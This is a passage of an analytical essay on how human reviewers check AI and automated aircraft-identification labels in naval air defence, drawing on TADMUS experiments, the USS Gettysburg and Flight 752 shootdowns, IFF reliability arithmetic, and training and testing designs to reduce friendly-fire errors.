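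A larger gap for anyone designing a check on firing decisions is that the experiment did not measure whether the prototype made officers less likely to shoot a harmless aircraft. More defensive action is good if the threat is real, but a display that made crews quicker to defend themselves against everything would have improved the same score. The officers rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. That is encouraging, but it is their opinion rather than a measured result, and they used this panel less than the ones above it.

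The researchers did not have the resources to test the parts separately, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the altitude plot, the priority list or simply having another screen. They also tested an earlier version, which had no map of its own. Hutchins and colleagues do not mention the trend arrow in their description of that version, so the test may not have included the feature that most directly answers Crowe's request. The researchers later dropped the comparison to normal values because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

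Officers rated the prototype's usefulness at almost six out of seven on average. But people can like a display that they have trouble using. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, tested the later version against three targets. Users were satisfied with it, and all said they enjoyed using it, but it missed the targets for ease of use and for completing 90% of tasks.

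### A shorter list of options changes the order given

St. John (1998) tested the response manager separately in *Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, giving 16 naval officers printed snapshots of air-defence situations. Each officer had up to 15 seconds to give an order and also rated how threatening the aircraft was. Five of the aircraft were labelled "assumed commercial" and three "assumed enemy", and all behaved somewhat provocatively.

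The officers saw the same eight snapshots with three versions of the response list. The first showed every option, from quiet monitoring to engagement. The second was tailored to the label, so an assumed airliner came with only five mild defensive options, while an assumed enemy came with everything except those five. The third showed every option and used colour to mark the ones that suited the label. St. John told the officers they could give any order, even one not on the list.

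With the short list, the officers gave milder orders for the assumed commercial aircraft, but their threat ratings did not change. The list apparently affected which actions they considered without changing how they saw the aircraft. Eight of the officers had served as tactical action officers or captains, and the short list influenced them as much as the others. They gave different orders even though they remembered the snapshots from one version to the next.

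The effect disappeared when the officers could see all the options with the suitable ones in colour. This suggests that it is riskier for an AI system to remove options than to recommend some of them. If a system wrongly labels an airliner as an enemy and then hides the milder responses, the reviewer may not think to wait or to ask for another reading. The experiment found no such effect for the assumed enemies, but St. John reports that an earlier one found it for both kinds of aircraft. The experiment used only 16 officers and eight still pictures, so its failure to find a difference in threat ratings or an effect of experience is weak evidence that there is none.

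Seven of the ten officers St. John asked preferred the coloured list. The other three wanted the full list with no recommendations. They worried that the system classified aircraft too early, and preferred to "stay on the fence" longer.

### What to put in front of a reviewer now

The TADMUS system drew on written rules and simulated sensor data. A current AI system can generate a proposed identity with a probability and a fluent justification. This gives designers more choices, but it also creates some new ways for the reviewer to be misled.

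Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that transparency, including explanations and measures of uncertainty, may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. Their caution is justified, because in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment a fuller explanation did not undo the harm from a shorter time limit.

An explanation can also make a wrong label more convincing. An AI system that had labelled the airliner a fighter could have supported the label with the six accurate indicators on Captain Rogers's list, such as the constant bearing and the radio silence. A reviewer who checked them one by one would have found them all true and become more confident in the wrong label.

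Testers should therefore count agreement with right and wrong labels separately. Suppose five hostile labels are right and ten are wrong, and an explanation raises reviewers' approval rate from 80% to 95% for the right labels and from 30% to 45% for the wrong ones. On average, the ship stops 0.75 more attackers (4.75 instead of 4) but fires on 1.5 more harmless aircraft (4.5 instead of 3). Testers who counted only agreement with the right labels would see the improvement and miss the harm.

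People who oversee AI systems want to know how they work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds each. Many began by checking every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for places where the AI was likely to be wrong. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many errors anyone caught. Looking for likely errors still seems sensible for air defence, where a note that the system often mislabels airliners that leave late would help a reviewer decide what to check first.

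The best evidence for having reviewers make a judgment before they see the label comes from luggage-screening experiments, in which hurrying did no measurable harm to people who looked at the bag first. However, these experiments did not test people judging an object that was moving closer. A reviewer who has recorded "hostile" may also defend that answer, since some officers in the TADMUS baseline tests kept their first assessment regardless of what happened next. It would be safer to ask her first for what she can see, such as the altitude and whether it is rising, and to let her leave the identity open.

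A list of twelve clues for and against takes too long to read, so the system should pick out the one that counts most against its label. For a hostile label, this is the clue with the lowest likelihood ratio. A steady climb with a ratio of 1/4 should rank above a position inside an airway with a ratio of 3/4. The study of Army analysts supports this indirectly, but a reviewer can still explain the clue away. The choice also depends on the system's own ratios, and if it learned them from exercises in which attackers often climbed, it will rank the climb too low.

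In the Toronto experiment, soldiers who knew the reliability of their identification aid used it more appropriately. A ship's screen should show the share of "hostile" labels that are correct under present conditions. For a reviewer who has read the morning's warning, it should also show a separate estimate based on the sensors alone.

The system could require a reason for each approval by making the reviewer select the piece of evidence that persuaded her. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm a reported descent before the captain fired, which is a simple version of this. The case for it is mostly common sense, but after a few hundred routine tracks, reviewers will select a reason without thinking. It would work better if the reviewer had to pick a specific reading, so that she could not choose "descending" for an aircraft the radar showed climbing.

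**A second system with different inputs.** One system might classify the track by its movements and another by its IFF replies and the airline timetable. Of the 15 hostile labels in the earlier example, five were right and ten wrong. Suppose the second system also labels all five attackers hostile. If it disagrees with eight of the wrong labels, seven hostile labels remain unopposed, and five of those (71%) are right. If it uses much the same data as the first system and disagrees with only two, 13 remain and 38% are right, hardly better than the 33% the reviewer started with. The second system's agreement would then reassure her for no good reason, as the missing IFF reply did for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

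### The cost in seconds

Each of these choices takes reviewer time. The estimates below assume that she needs two seconds to read each of six items before seeing the label, and three seconds to record what she saw. These and the other figures are guesses, which a navy should replace with times from its own crews. The last two columns compare the estimates with the 304 seconds left to review the aircraft in the earlier example and the 23 seconds left for the missile.

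| Choice | Seconds | Share of 304 s | Share of 23 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the label | 15 | 5% | 65% |
| Read the strongest contrary evidence | 5 | 2% | 22% |
| Read the confidence figure | 3 | 1% | 13% |
| Select a reason | 8 | 3% | 35% |
| Second system agrees | 2 | 1% | 9% |
| Second system disagrees | 20 | 7% | 87% |

All five take 33 seconds if the two systems agree and 51 if they do not. For a single aircraft five minutes away, the reviewer has plenty of time. With six aircraft at once, she has about 50 seconds for each, which is just enough unless the systems disagree about several of them. For the missile, she does not have time for all five. If the systems agree, she could read the contrary evidence, the confidence figure and the second system's answer in ten seconds and have 13 left to decide.

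Quick decisions need a different screen from decisions that allow time to study the evidence. The TADMUS display put the parts for quick decisions in its upper half and the more detailed evidence below. An AI system could go further and choose the layout from the time remaining, which it should calculate from the track's measured speed and range. If it used the label instead, a track wrongly labelled "missile" would get the quick layout, without the detailed evidence that might have exposed the error.

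### A screen for one climbing track

Suppose an aircraft took off from a shared airfield 45 nautical miles from the ship and is now 28 miles away, flying towards the ship at 360 knots. It will be ten miles away in three minutes. Launch takes place 17 seconds after the decision, so the reviewer has 163 seconds to decide. The AI system has labelled the track a probable fighter, but she cannot see the label yet.

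The reviewer's screen first plots three altitude readings taken a minute apart: 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 feet. An arrow beside the last one points up. The speed, course and airway appear below, along with the IFF replies and the range from which the set accepted each one. She records "8,000, climbing" and leaves the identity open. This takes 15 seconds.

The label then appears, with a note that one in three such labels has been right under these conditions, and this panel:

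| | Fighter | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Military IFF reply; no answer to the radio call; three miles off the centreline | Steady climb; civil IFF reply |
| Strongest evidence against | Steady climb | Military IFF reply, accepted from about 45 miles |
| Missing | No radar signals detected | A scheduled flight, 27 minutes late, that nobody has seen |
| Assumptions | The military reply came from this aircraft; its pilot is imitating a civil code | The military reply came from another aircraft; the pilot did not hear the call |

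The important detail is that the set accepted the military reply from about 45 miles, where the airfield is, while the aircraft is at 28 miles. To notice this on the Vincennes, the operator would have had to remember where he had left the range gate.

Likelihood ratios can show how much depends on whether the military reply came from this aircraft. In this example with invented values, the climb has a ratio of 1/4, the civil code 1/3, and the silence and the distance from the centreline 3/2 each. The military reply has a ratio of 10 if it came from this aircraft and 1 if it did not. Multiplying these ratios assumes that the clues are independent given the aircraft's identity.

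| Belief that the track is hostile, before these clues | Without the military reply | With the military reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 32% |
| 60%, after a warning | 22% | 74% |

A reviewer who has read a warning should think the aircraft is probably harmless if the reply came from the airfield, and probably hostile if it came from the aircraft. Where the reply came from matters more than anything else on the screen, so the most useful feature is a button that moves the range gate to the track and repeats the query. The "engage" option stays on the list with "query again", "call by radio" and "wait", because hiding any of them might change her decision.

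Reading the contrary evidence and the confidence figure takes eight seconds, and the new query takes perhaps ten. If the query returns only the civil code and the IFF set is working, she rejects the engagement and spends eight seconds selecting "military reply not from this track" as her reason. She has used 41 seconds and has 122 left. The aircraft stays on her priority list with its altitude plot open, so if it starts to descend, she can look at the track again before it comes within ten miles.

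## Telling the crew what is not working: USS Gettysburg

The reviewer in that example rejects the engagement because a second IFF query returns only a civil code, a result she can rely on only if the IFF set is working. If the set had failed, the query would have returned nothing, and she might have taken the lack of a reply as another sign that the aircraft was a fighter. Something similar happened in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and narrowly missed a second.

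The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. The public version leaves out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the group of ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that had been attacking ships off Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, and the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

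The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several things that then went wrong at once. While the jets were returning to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which reduced the coverage of its main air-search radar. The cruiser's IFF system and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead both malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

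At about 11:25 p.m. GMT the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets and was coming in to land. The two men aboard saw the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18, which was a minute behind the first and had just taken fuel from it. The second crew considered ejecting, but the pilot asked for "one more second" as he lit the afterburners, and they stayed in the aircraft. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft. They landed safely. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact, but the crew saw it explode in the water. The Gettysburg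 also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

Air Force Times reports that a military lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice something wrong, when he saw friendly symbols on a track that had been marked as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was running the staff's watch, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

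That delay probably did not cause the second launch, because the missiles were only about a minute apart. It mainly endangered the third jet and anyone else still in the air. The investigators concluded, however, that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

### What the crew believed

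The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the Gettysburg had been fending off missiles and drones shortly before. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported some confusion about whether that attack had ended.

They also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which probably did more harm than the expectation of an attack. If no friendly jet is in the air, an unknown object flying towards the carrier has few innocent explanations. The carrier's crew knew how many jets had taken off and how many had come back, so a running count on the cruiser's screen could have corrected the mistake. Instead, some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged.

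A jet coming in to land also looks more like an attacker than the airliner of 1988 did, because it is descending towards the ships. Speed is a better clue than descent. The cruise missile in the earlier example flies at 583 knots, and a jet must slow to a fraction of that to land on a carrier.

Finally, the crew believed their equipment was working. Several of them told investigators that the IFF system had often failed during the deployment. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in an encrypted military mode did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with the radar data that ships share. But the people on watch during the shootdown did not know it was failing then. The Washington Times links this to the watch change, when new operators came on duty unaware of the fault.

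### How much silence is worth

Suppose that a friendly jet answers an IFF query with probability r, and that a cruise missile never answers. The likelihood ratio of silence, for a missile against a friendly jet, is then:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − r)

If the set is working, r might be 95%, so silence has a ratio of 20 and is strong evidence of a missile. Silence is no evidence if the set has failed, because r is then zero and the ratio is 1. The table applies Bayes' rule to these invented figures.

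| Belief that the track is hostile, before the query | Silence, 95% of friendly jets answer | Silence, 50% answer | Silence, none can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 60%, if friendly aircraft are thought to have landed | 97% | 75% | 60% |

An officer who starts out 60% sure that he is looking at a missile becomes almost certain if he thinks the set is working. If the set is broken, he should still be only 60% sure. His mistake comes from not knowing that the set is broken. He has read his screen correctly and reasoned correctly from what he was told, so training him to resist his expectations would do little to prevent this mistake.

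Even without being told, he could still have been more cautious, because the set had failed so often. If he had thought there was a one in ten chance that it was dead, he should have expected silence from a friendly jet 14.5% of the time instead of 5%. That modest doubt would have cut the strength of the evidence by about two thirds, from a ratio of 20 to about 7.

The doubt matters even more when several tracks are silent. Suppose three tracks are either all missiles or all friendly jets, and none of them answers. An officer who multiplies the three ratios of 20 gets 8,000, which would convince almost anyone that they are missiles. But a dead set makes all three jets seem silent. If the set has a one-in-ten chance of being dead, the correct combined ratio is only about 10. Three silent jets returning from the same mission should also make him wonder whether the receiver is working.

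Friendly jets report their identity and position over Link 16, the data link that connects them with the ships, so a track with no IFF reply and no Link 16 report seems to have failed two independent checks. The investigators found that the Gettysburg also had trouble with those position reports. If both systems were failing, the missing Link 16 report was no further evidence that the track wasn't friendly.

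### What else went wrong

Link 16 had been performing badly for weeks. On the day of the shootdown, it was out from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It came back more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired, which may have encouraged people to think the problem was over.

The cruiser's crew had also hardly worked with the group they were defending. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the others. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Nobody from the Gettysburg helped plan the strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would return.

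Investigators faulted the watch for a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. They wrote that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Lieutenant Montford had at least said "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes, but the investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain had lost track of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain awareness of it.

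Even an assertive crew member has no reason to challenge the captain if he thinks the IFF set works and the friendly jets are aboard. More forceful backup would have helped only if somebody in the room had doubted one of those beliefs or noticed the "multiple data points" that investigators said should have shown the aircraft were friendly.

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it lists from that night. Senior Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected cruisers and other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, as well as retraining crews.

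### How far the inquiry blames expectation

Expectation plays a small part in the findings. The investigation's phrase "expectation and false belief", quoted by Air Force Times, refers to the belief that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions neither expectation nor IFF. The causes it gives are too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group.

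This is quite different from the scenario fulfilment that Admiral Fogarty suspected in 1988. The findings the Navy has published do not report anyone on the Gettysburg misreading a number. The screen showed "unknown", and people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Expecting Houthi missiles presumably made that conclusion easier to reach, but the investigators did not draw that inference in the published findings.

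Automation bias may be a better description. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command missed red flags and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits the definition if they followed the system despite having contrary evidence in front of them. Nobody outside the inquiry can be sure without knowing what each person was looking at.

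The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, but held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. This seems fair about the IFF, since weeks of faults had given him reason to distrust a missing reply even if nobody had told him about that night's failure. It is less fair if it suggests that a better captain would be enough. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk the group had accumulated.

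### Flight 752 and a radar pointing the wrong way

Faulty equipment can also produce false evidence. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off, and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit's crew had moved it and then failed to realign its radar, so the directions it displayed were wrong by 107 degrees. Iran's air defences had also received an alert about incoming missiles. The airliner appeared to the operator to be approaching from a direction where he might expect an attack. He could not get a message through to his command centre, and he fired without permission.

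If this is true, the operator, like the watch on the Gettysburg, trusted equipment that nobody had told him was faulty. He might have hesitated if he had seen a warning beside the track that the crew had not checked the radar's alignment since the move. Expecting an attack would also have made the false direction more believable. But a misaligned radar still measures range, speed and height correctly, so the misalignment could explain why a departing airliner seemed to be approaching, but not why the operator thought it was a missile about to strike when it was climbing.

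Iran's account is also doubtful because Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and because it was investigating its own forces. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it called Iran's official account misleading and superficial and criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open to airliners that night. Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that Iran's final report did not properly explain why the unit had fired. The misaligned radar is therefore a plausible cause that outsiders have not been able to check, and Flight 752 is weak evidence about how much the operator's expectations mattered.

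### The aircraft lost in 2026

Even less is known about two more recent cases. U.S. CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, but did not specify the weapon. Air Data News relays reports, based on officials familiar with the early findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired at all three. The military has not confirmed this. If it is true, the person who made the mistake was probably a pilot, whose information and time to decide would have been quite different from those of a crew at a console.

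On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that another US aircraft had incorrectly targeted the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command has not made clear whether anything hit the jet. An unnamed US official told Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*) that American forces had fired on it. A full investigation is under way.

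Both losses happened during or soon after real Iranian attacks, so the people who fired had reason to expect a threat. No inquiry has found that this expectation distorted what they saw, and the cause may instead have been a broken transponder, a bad data link or the selection of the wrong target. The Pentagon has announced that it will replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which is broad enough to cover all of these causes.

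### Showing equipment status beside the identity

A ship's screen should show a sensor's condition beside any identity that depends on it. On the Gettysburg, "unknown" could mean that an aircraft had not answered a working IFF set or that the set could not receive its reply. These cases need different labels, such as "no reply" and "IFF not working". A warning light elsewhere in the room is not enough, because the reviewer would have to remember it while judging the track, much as the officers in 1988 had to remember altitudes.

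A light also works badly for faults that come and go. If it is on for half the deployment, people will ignore it. A more useful display would show how many aircraft already known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter and the early-warning aircraft overhead, have answered in the last few minutes. If only two of nine are answering, r is about 22% and silence has a ratio of 1.3, so it is very weak evidence. The display would also reveal a set that passes its own internal checks but has the wrong codes loaded, like the one at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. It would not reveal a failed transponder on one aircraft, which was the other fault in that accident. The count should exclude old replies that are still on the screen, or a failing set will appear to work.

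Each watch should hand over a short list of what is broken, what has been failing on and off, and which identities depend on those systems. The incoming officer should then query a known friendly aircraft himself, which takes a few seconds and does not rely on his predecessor's memory. He should also ask how many friendly aircraft are still out. Avoiding a watch change while jets are returning to the carrier would be sensible, though a ship under attack for days may have little choice.

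An AI system needs the same information. If its designers record "no reply" and "no working receiver" as the same value, a model that has learned that missiles do not send replies will treat a broken receiver as evidence of a missile. The model needs a separate input for the state of the receiver, and training examples in which the receiver has failed. When the receiver fails, the system should give the missing reply a ratio of 1 and recalculate. In the table's example, its estimate would drop from 97% to 60%, and the screen should show the reason. Testers can check this by replaying recorded friendly flights with the IFF data removed. If the system then labels many more of them hostile, it is still treating the missing replies as evidence.

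Lower confidence will not protect anyone if the ship treats every unidentified track as an enemy, so the default identity has to change as well. The system will also give real missiles lower confidence whenever the IFF set is down, which is a drawback. For a track that could arrive in 93 seconds, the ship would have to rely on what still works, chiefly speed and height from the radar. The landing jets would have been slow, but a Houthi drone can be slow too, so with a broken set the crew may have to ask the carrier by voice which aircraft are on their way in.

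## Training and testing with cases that contradict the expectation

A crew will ask the carrier which jets are still out only if someone suspects that a silent track might be one of them. Crews have little reason to suspect this in an exercise built to practise shooting down missiles, because nearly every unidentified track turns out to be an attacker.

If 19 of every 20 unknown tracks in a crew's exercises are attackers, a crew that calls every track hostile will be right 95% of the time. Expecting an attacker is reasonable in the exercise, but the crew may assume the same odds at sea. If a track there climbs steadily and transmits a civil code, with the likelihood ratios of 1/4 and 1/3 from the earlier example, an officer who starts at 95% will still think it 61% likely to be hostile. In a strait where one unknown track in 100 is an attacker, the correct probability is below 0.1%.

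The exercise will not expose the problem either. It includes so few harmless tracks that the crew can raise hardly any false alarms, so the instructors see a fast crew with an excellent score.

### Drones that fly like airliners

Admiral Fogarty proposed in the 1988 U.S. Department of Defense report that some incoming drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the proper IFF modes and codes, close to drones simulating an attack. Alternatively, pilots playing the enemy could imitate airliners. General Crist suggested that battle simulations also measure how overload and stress affect participants.

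Fogarty did not say what share of the drones should imitate airliners. If it is one in ten, a crew that fires at everything still scores 90%. The tests also need attackers that look like airliners. A crew whose only surprises are airliners that look hostile will learn to hold fire, and the captain of the Stark erred by holding fire. A good exercise would include both a late, silent airliner three miles off its centreline and an attacker that stays in the airway and transmits a civil code.

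### Three training methods from TADMUS

The Navy's TADMUS programme developed several kinds of training alongside its display. In one of these, stress exposure training, instructors first explain how stress affects people, then teach ways of coping with it, and finally have trainees practise their jobs while noise, workload and time pressure gradually increase. This may help an officer who knows he should check the altitude but forgets to when people are shouting, but it doesn't directly address what he expects to see.

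Team self-correction teaches a crew to find its own mistakes. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The team holds a briefing and runs a scenario, while observers note good and poor teamwork and score three critical events.
2. An instructor replays the scenario on the TADMUS display, pausing at the moments that mattered, and the team discusses its decisions.
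3. The team reviews how its members shared information, communicated, led and supported each other, and sets goals for the next run.
4. The officer playing the captain briefs those goals, the team runs a second scenario, and he leads the next review himself. Members have to recall specific examples of what they did well and badly.

The replay is probably the most useful part for countering expectancy bias. If the Vincennes crew had reviewed the engagement from memory, several of them would have agreed that the aircraft descended.

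The third method deals most directly with beliefs. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes the method, which is based on interviews with officers about real encounters. An officer first builds a story around his assessment, covering what must already have happened if it is true, what should be happening now, and what will happen next. He tests the story against the data and tries to explain whatever does not fit. He then evaluates the resulting story and builds a different one if it needs too many unlikely assumptions. Meanwhile, he plans for the possibility that he is wrong.

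In one example from the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, an unknown aircraft appeared at close range, headed for an American ship, ignored a radio warning, and then began to circle. The tactical action officer thought a Libyan pilot had come to attack and his radar had broken. The captain thought a friendly pilot with a broken radio was flying a poor version of the triangle that returning aircraft used to identify themselves. Both explanations assumed broken equipment, but an attacker without a working radar had little reason to circle in plain view, so the captain's required fewer strained assumptions. He kept his weapons ready in case he was wrong, but his explanation proved correct.

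To bring out hidden assumptions, the instructor tells trainees that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is false, although everything they observed is true, and asks how that could be. When they offer an explanation, the instructor says the crystal ball rules that out too, and they have to find another. After about 30 minutes of practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without prompting.

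Officers also learn to keep thinking only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious and the situation is unusual. In the interviews, less experienced officers tended to think they had run out of time once the ship was within the enemy weapon's range listed in the manual. More experienced officers asked at what range this enemy had actually fired before, which often gave them more time to decide.

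The danger of this method is that it trains people to explain away contrary evidence, which is how officers in the studies of air-defence cues held on to their first idea. The evaluation step guards against this only if the officer notices how many excuses he has made.

In the crystal ball exercise, trainees also question only the conclusion, not the observations, so a crew that hears "descending" will build its story around a descent. It would be worth having trainees question the reports too, by telling them that the aircraft is not descending and asking why somebody said it was. They might answer that he read out the range instead of the altitude, typed an old track number or repeated a colleague. On the Gettysburg, asking how a silent track could be friendly might have led somebody to the broken IFF set.

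### What the trials found

Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. In both trials, they paused a simulated scenario three times and asked officers about a track. In the first, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while a control group of 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second, which had no control group, the researchers compared 35 officers' answers before and after two two-hour training sessions.

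| Average per pause, except the last row | First trial: control group | First trial: trained | Second trial: before | Second trial: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items of contrary evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of contrary evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Possible identities or intentions listed | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert, in one scenario of two | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

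In the first trial, the differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance. The increase in contrary evidence held up in both trials and is the result most relevant to expectancy bias. Trained officers in the first trial were also about twice as likely to plan for when they might have to fire (13% versus 6%).

The figures for agreement come from only one scenario in each trial, and training made no difference in the other. In the second trial, the increase was statistically significant only at the first pause. The only expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios.

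In the first trial's successful scenario, an aircraft might have been on a search-and-rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely than trained ones to call it hostile, and the expert agreed with those who wanted to help with the search. The difference could reflect either better judgement among trained officers or a general reluctance to call aircraft hostile. A matching scenario with a real attacker would have shown which.

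The researchers also asked for contrary evidence and gave the officers a pause to think of it. Officers who can list such evidence when asked may not look for it while a track closes at six miles a minute. The officers also could not query a track, turn the ship or fire. Almost every unknown track in the scenarios failed to answer IFF, so a missing reply did not help the officers identify a track. That is good practice for when the IFF set is broken, but a crew with a working set would be wrong to ignore a missing reply.

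Such training did not appear to lower officers' confidence, which should reassure any commanders who worry that it makes officers hesitate. Confidence rose slightly in both trials, though the increases were not statistically significant. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues also found no drop in confidence with an Army version of the training (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*). Higher confidence is desirable, however, only where accuracy also improves.

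In the programme's final experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. Teaching everything the programme had developed would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they chose five and a half hours of training on decisions and teamwork and gave stress management a lower priority. When they described the experiment in 1999, half of the teams had taken part and there were no results yet.

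*Application Of Cognitive Load Theory* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013) later used an experiment with training and a decision support system, probably the same experiment, to develop a measure that combines workload with team performance. A crew can score well on such a measure and still shoot at the wrong aircraft. The experiment also tested the training and the system together, so it is hard to tell which part helped. Five earlier teams had used the system without the training, but that is very few for a comparison.

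### What "speak up" leaves out

Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998), in *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, gave Patriot teams communication training and tested them on two aircraft identification tasks. One was the kind they routinely practised. The other was rarer and harder, with conflicting information about unknown aircraft, as on the Vincennes. The training sometimes improved the teams' communication but not their performance. Teams that had worked together for more hours did better, but only on the routine task.

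The Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg shootdown blamed too little forceful backup and too little training together. Given this result, more of either might not help crews handle such a case better unless they practise with conflicting evidence. The comparison is loose because a Patriot team is much smaller than a carrier group. More time with the group might also have taught the Gettysburg crew specifics such as how the jets would return.

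A sailor who is told only to speak up still doesn't know what to say. On the Vincennes, Lieutenant Montford said "possible COMAIR," which was only a conclusion. The captain could have checked a report such as "Eight thousand feet and climbing, from my panel just now." Cohen and colleagues were testing a team version of their training along these lines. Leaders regularly report which evidence is missing, unreliable or conflicting, so that others know what is worth volunteering, and members play the crystal ball for each other.

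In a training exercise, an instructor could give only one junior operator the decisive evidence that contradicts the expectation. The instructor would then score the exercise on whether the captain hears that evidence, rather than just an opinion, before he decides.

The War Zone reports that the Navy started 15 training initiatives after the shootdown, led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. The initiatives may work well, but the officials who announced them gave no measured results. A simple test would be to disable the IFF set in a simulator without telling the crew, simulate friendly jets returning, and compare how many crews fire on them before and after the training.

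### Testing the reviewer and the machine together

A common way to evaluate a decision aid is to compare work with and without it. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated missions, alternating between missions with and without an autonomous decision aid. The aid gave them a better balance of performance and workload. This overall comparison is useful, but anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard also needs to know what happens when the aid is wrong.

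Suppose a navy tests 30 reviewers with an AI system that labels tracks. Each sees the same 200 recorded tracks, whose true identities the testers know:

| True identity | System's label | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 175 |
| Harmless | Hostile | 10 |
| Attacker | Hostile | 10 |
| Attacker | Harmless | 5 |

At 20 seconds a track, this takes a little over an hour. The testers randomly assign 15 reviewers to read a warning of an attack beforehand and the other 15 to read a routine briefing. Both groups see the same track data, so any difference between them larger than chance must come from the warning. Within each group, half of the reviewers see a track's civil code before its departure from the airway, and half see it afterwards. The testers change the order only of clues whose timing carries no information.

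They count wrong approvals (engagements of harmless tracks) and wrong rejections (refusals to engage attackers), and they time each decision. Ten times per reviewer, the screen goes blank and asks whether the track was climbing or descending. Reviewers must not know in advance which tracks will bring a question, a precaution that Cohen and colleagues also took. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

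| | Routine briefing | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, out of 150 | 15 (10%) | 45 (30%) |
| Wrong rejections, out of 150 | 15 (10%) | 6 (4%) |
| Climbs reported as descents, out of 150 questions | 3 | 3 |
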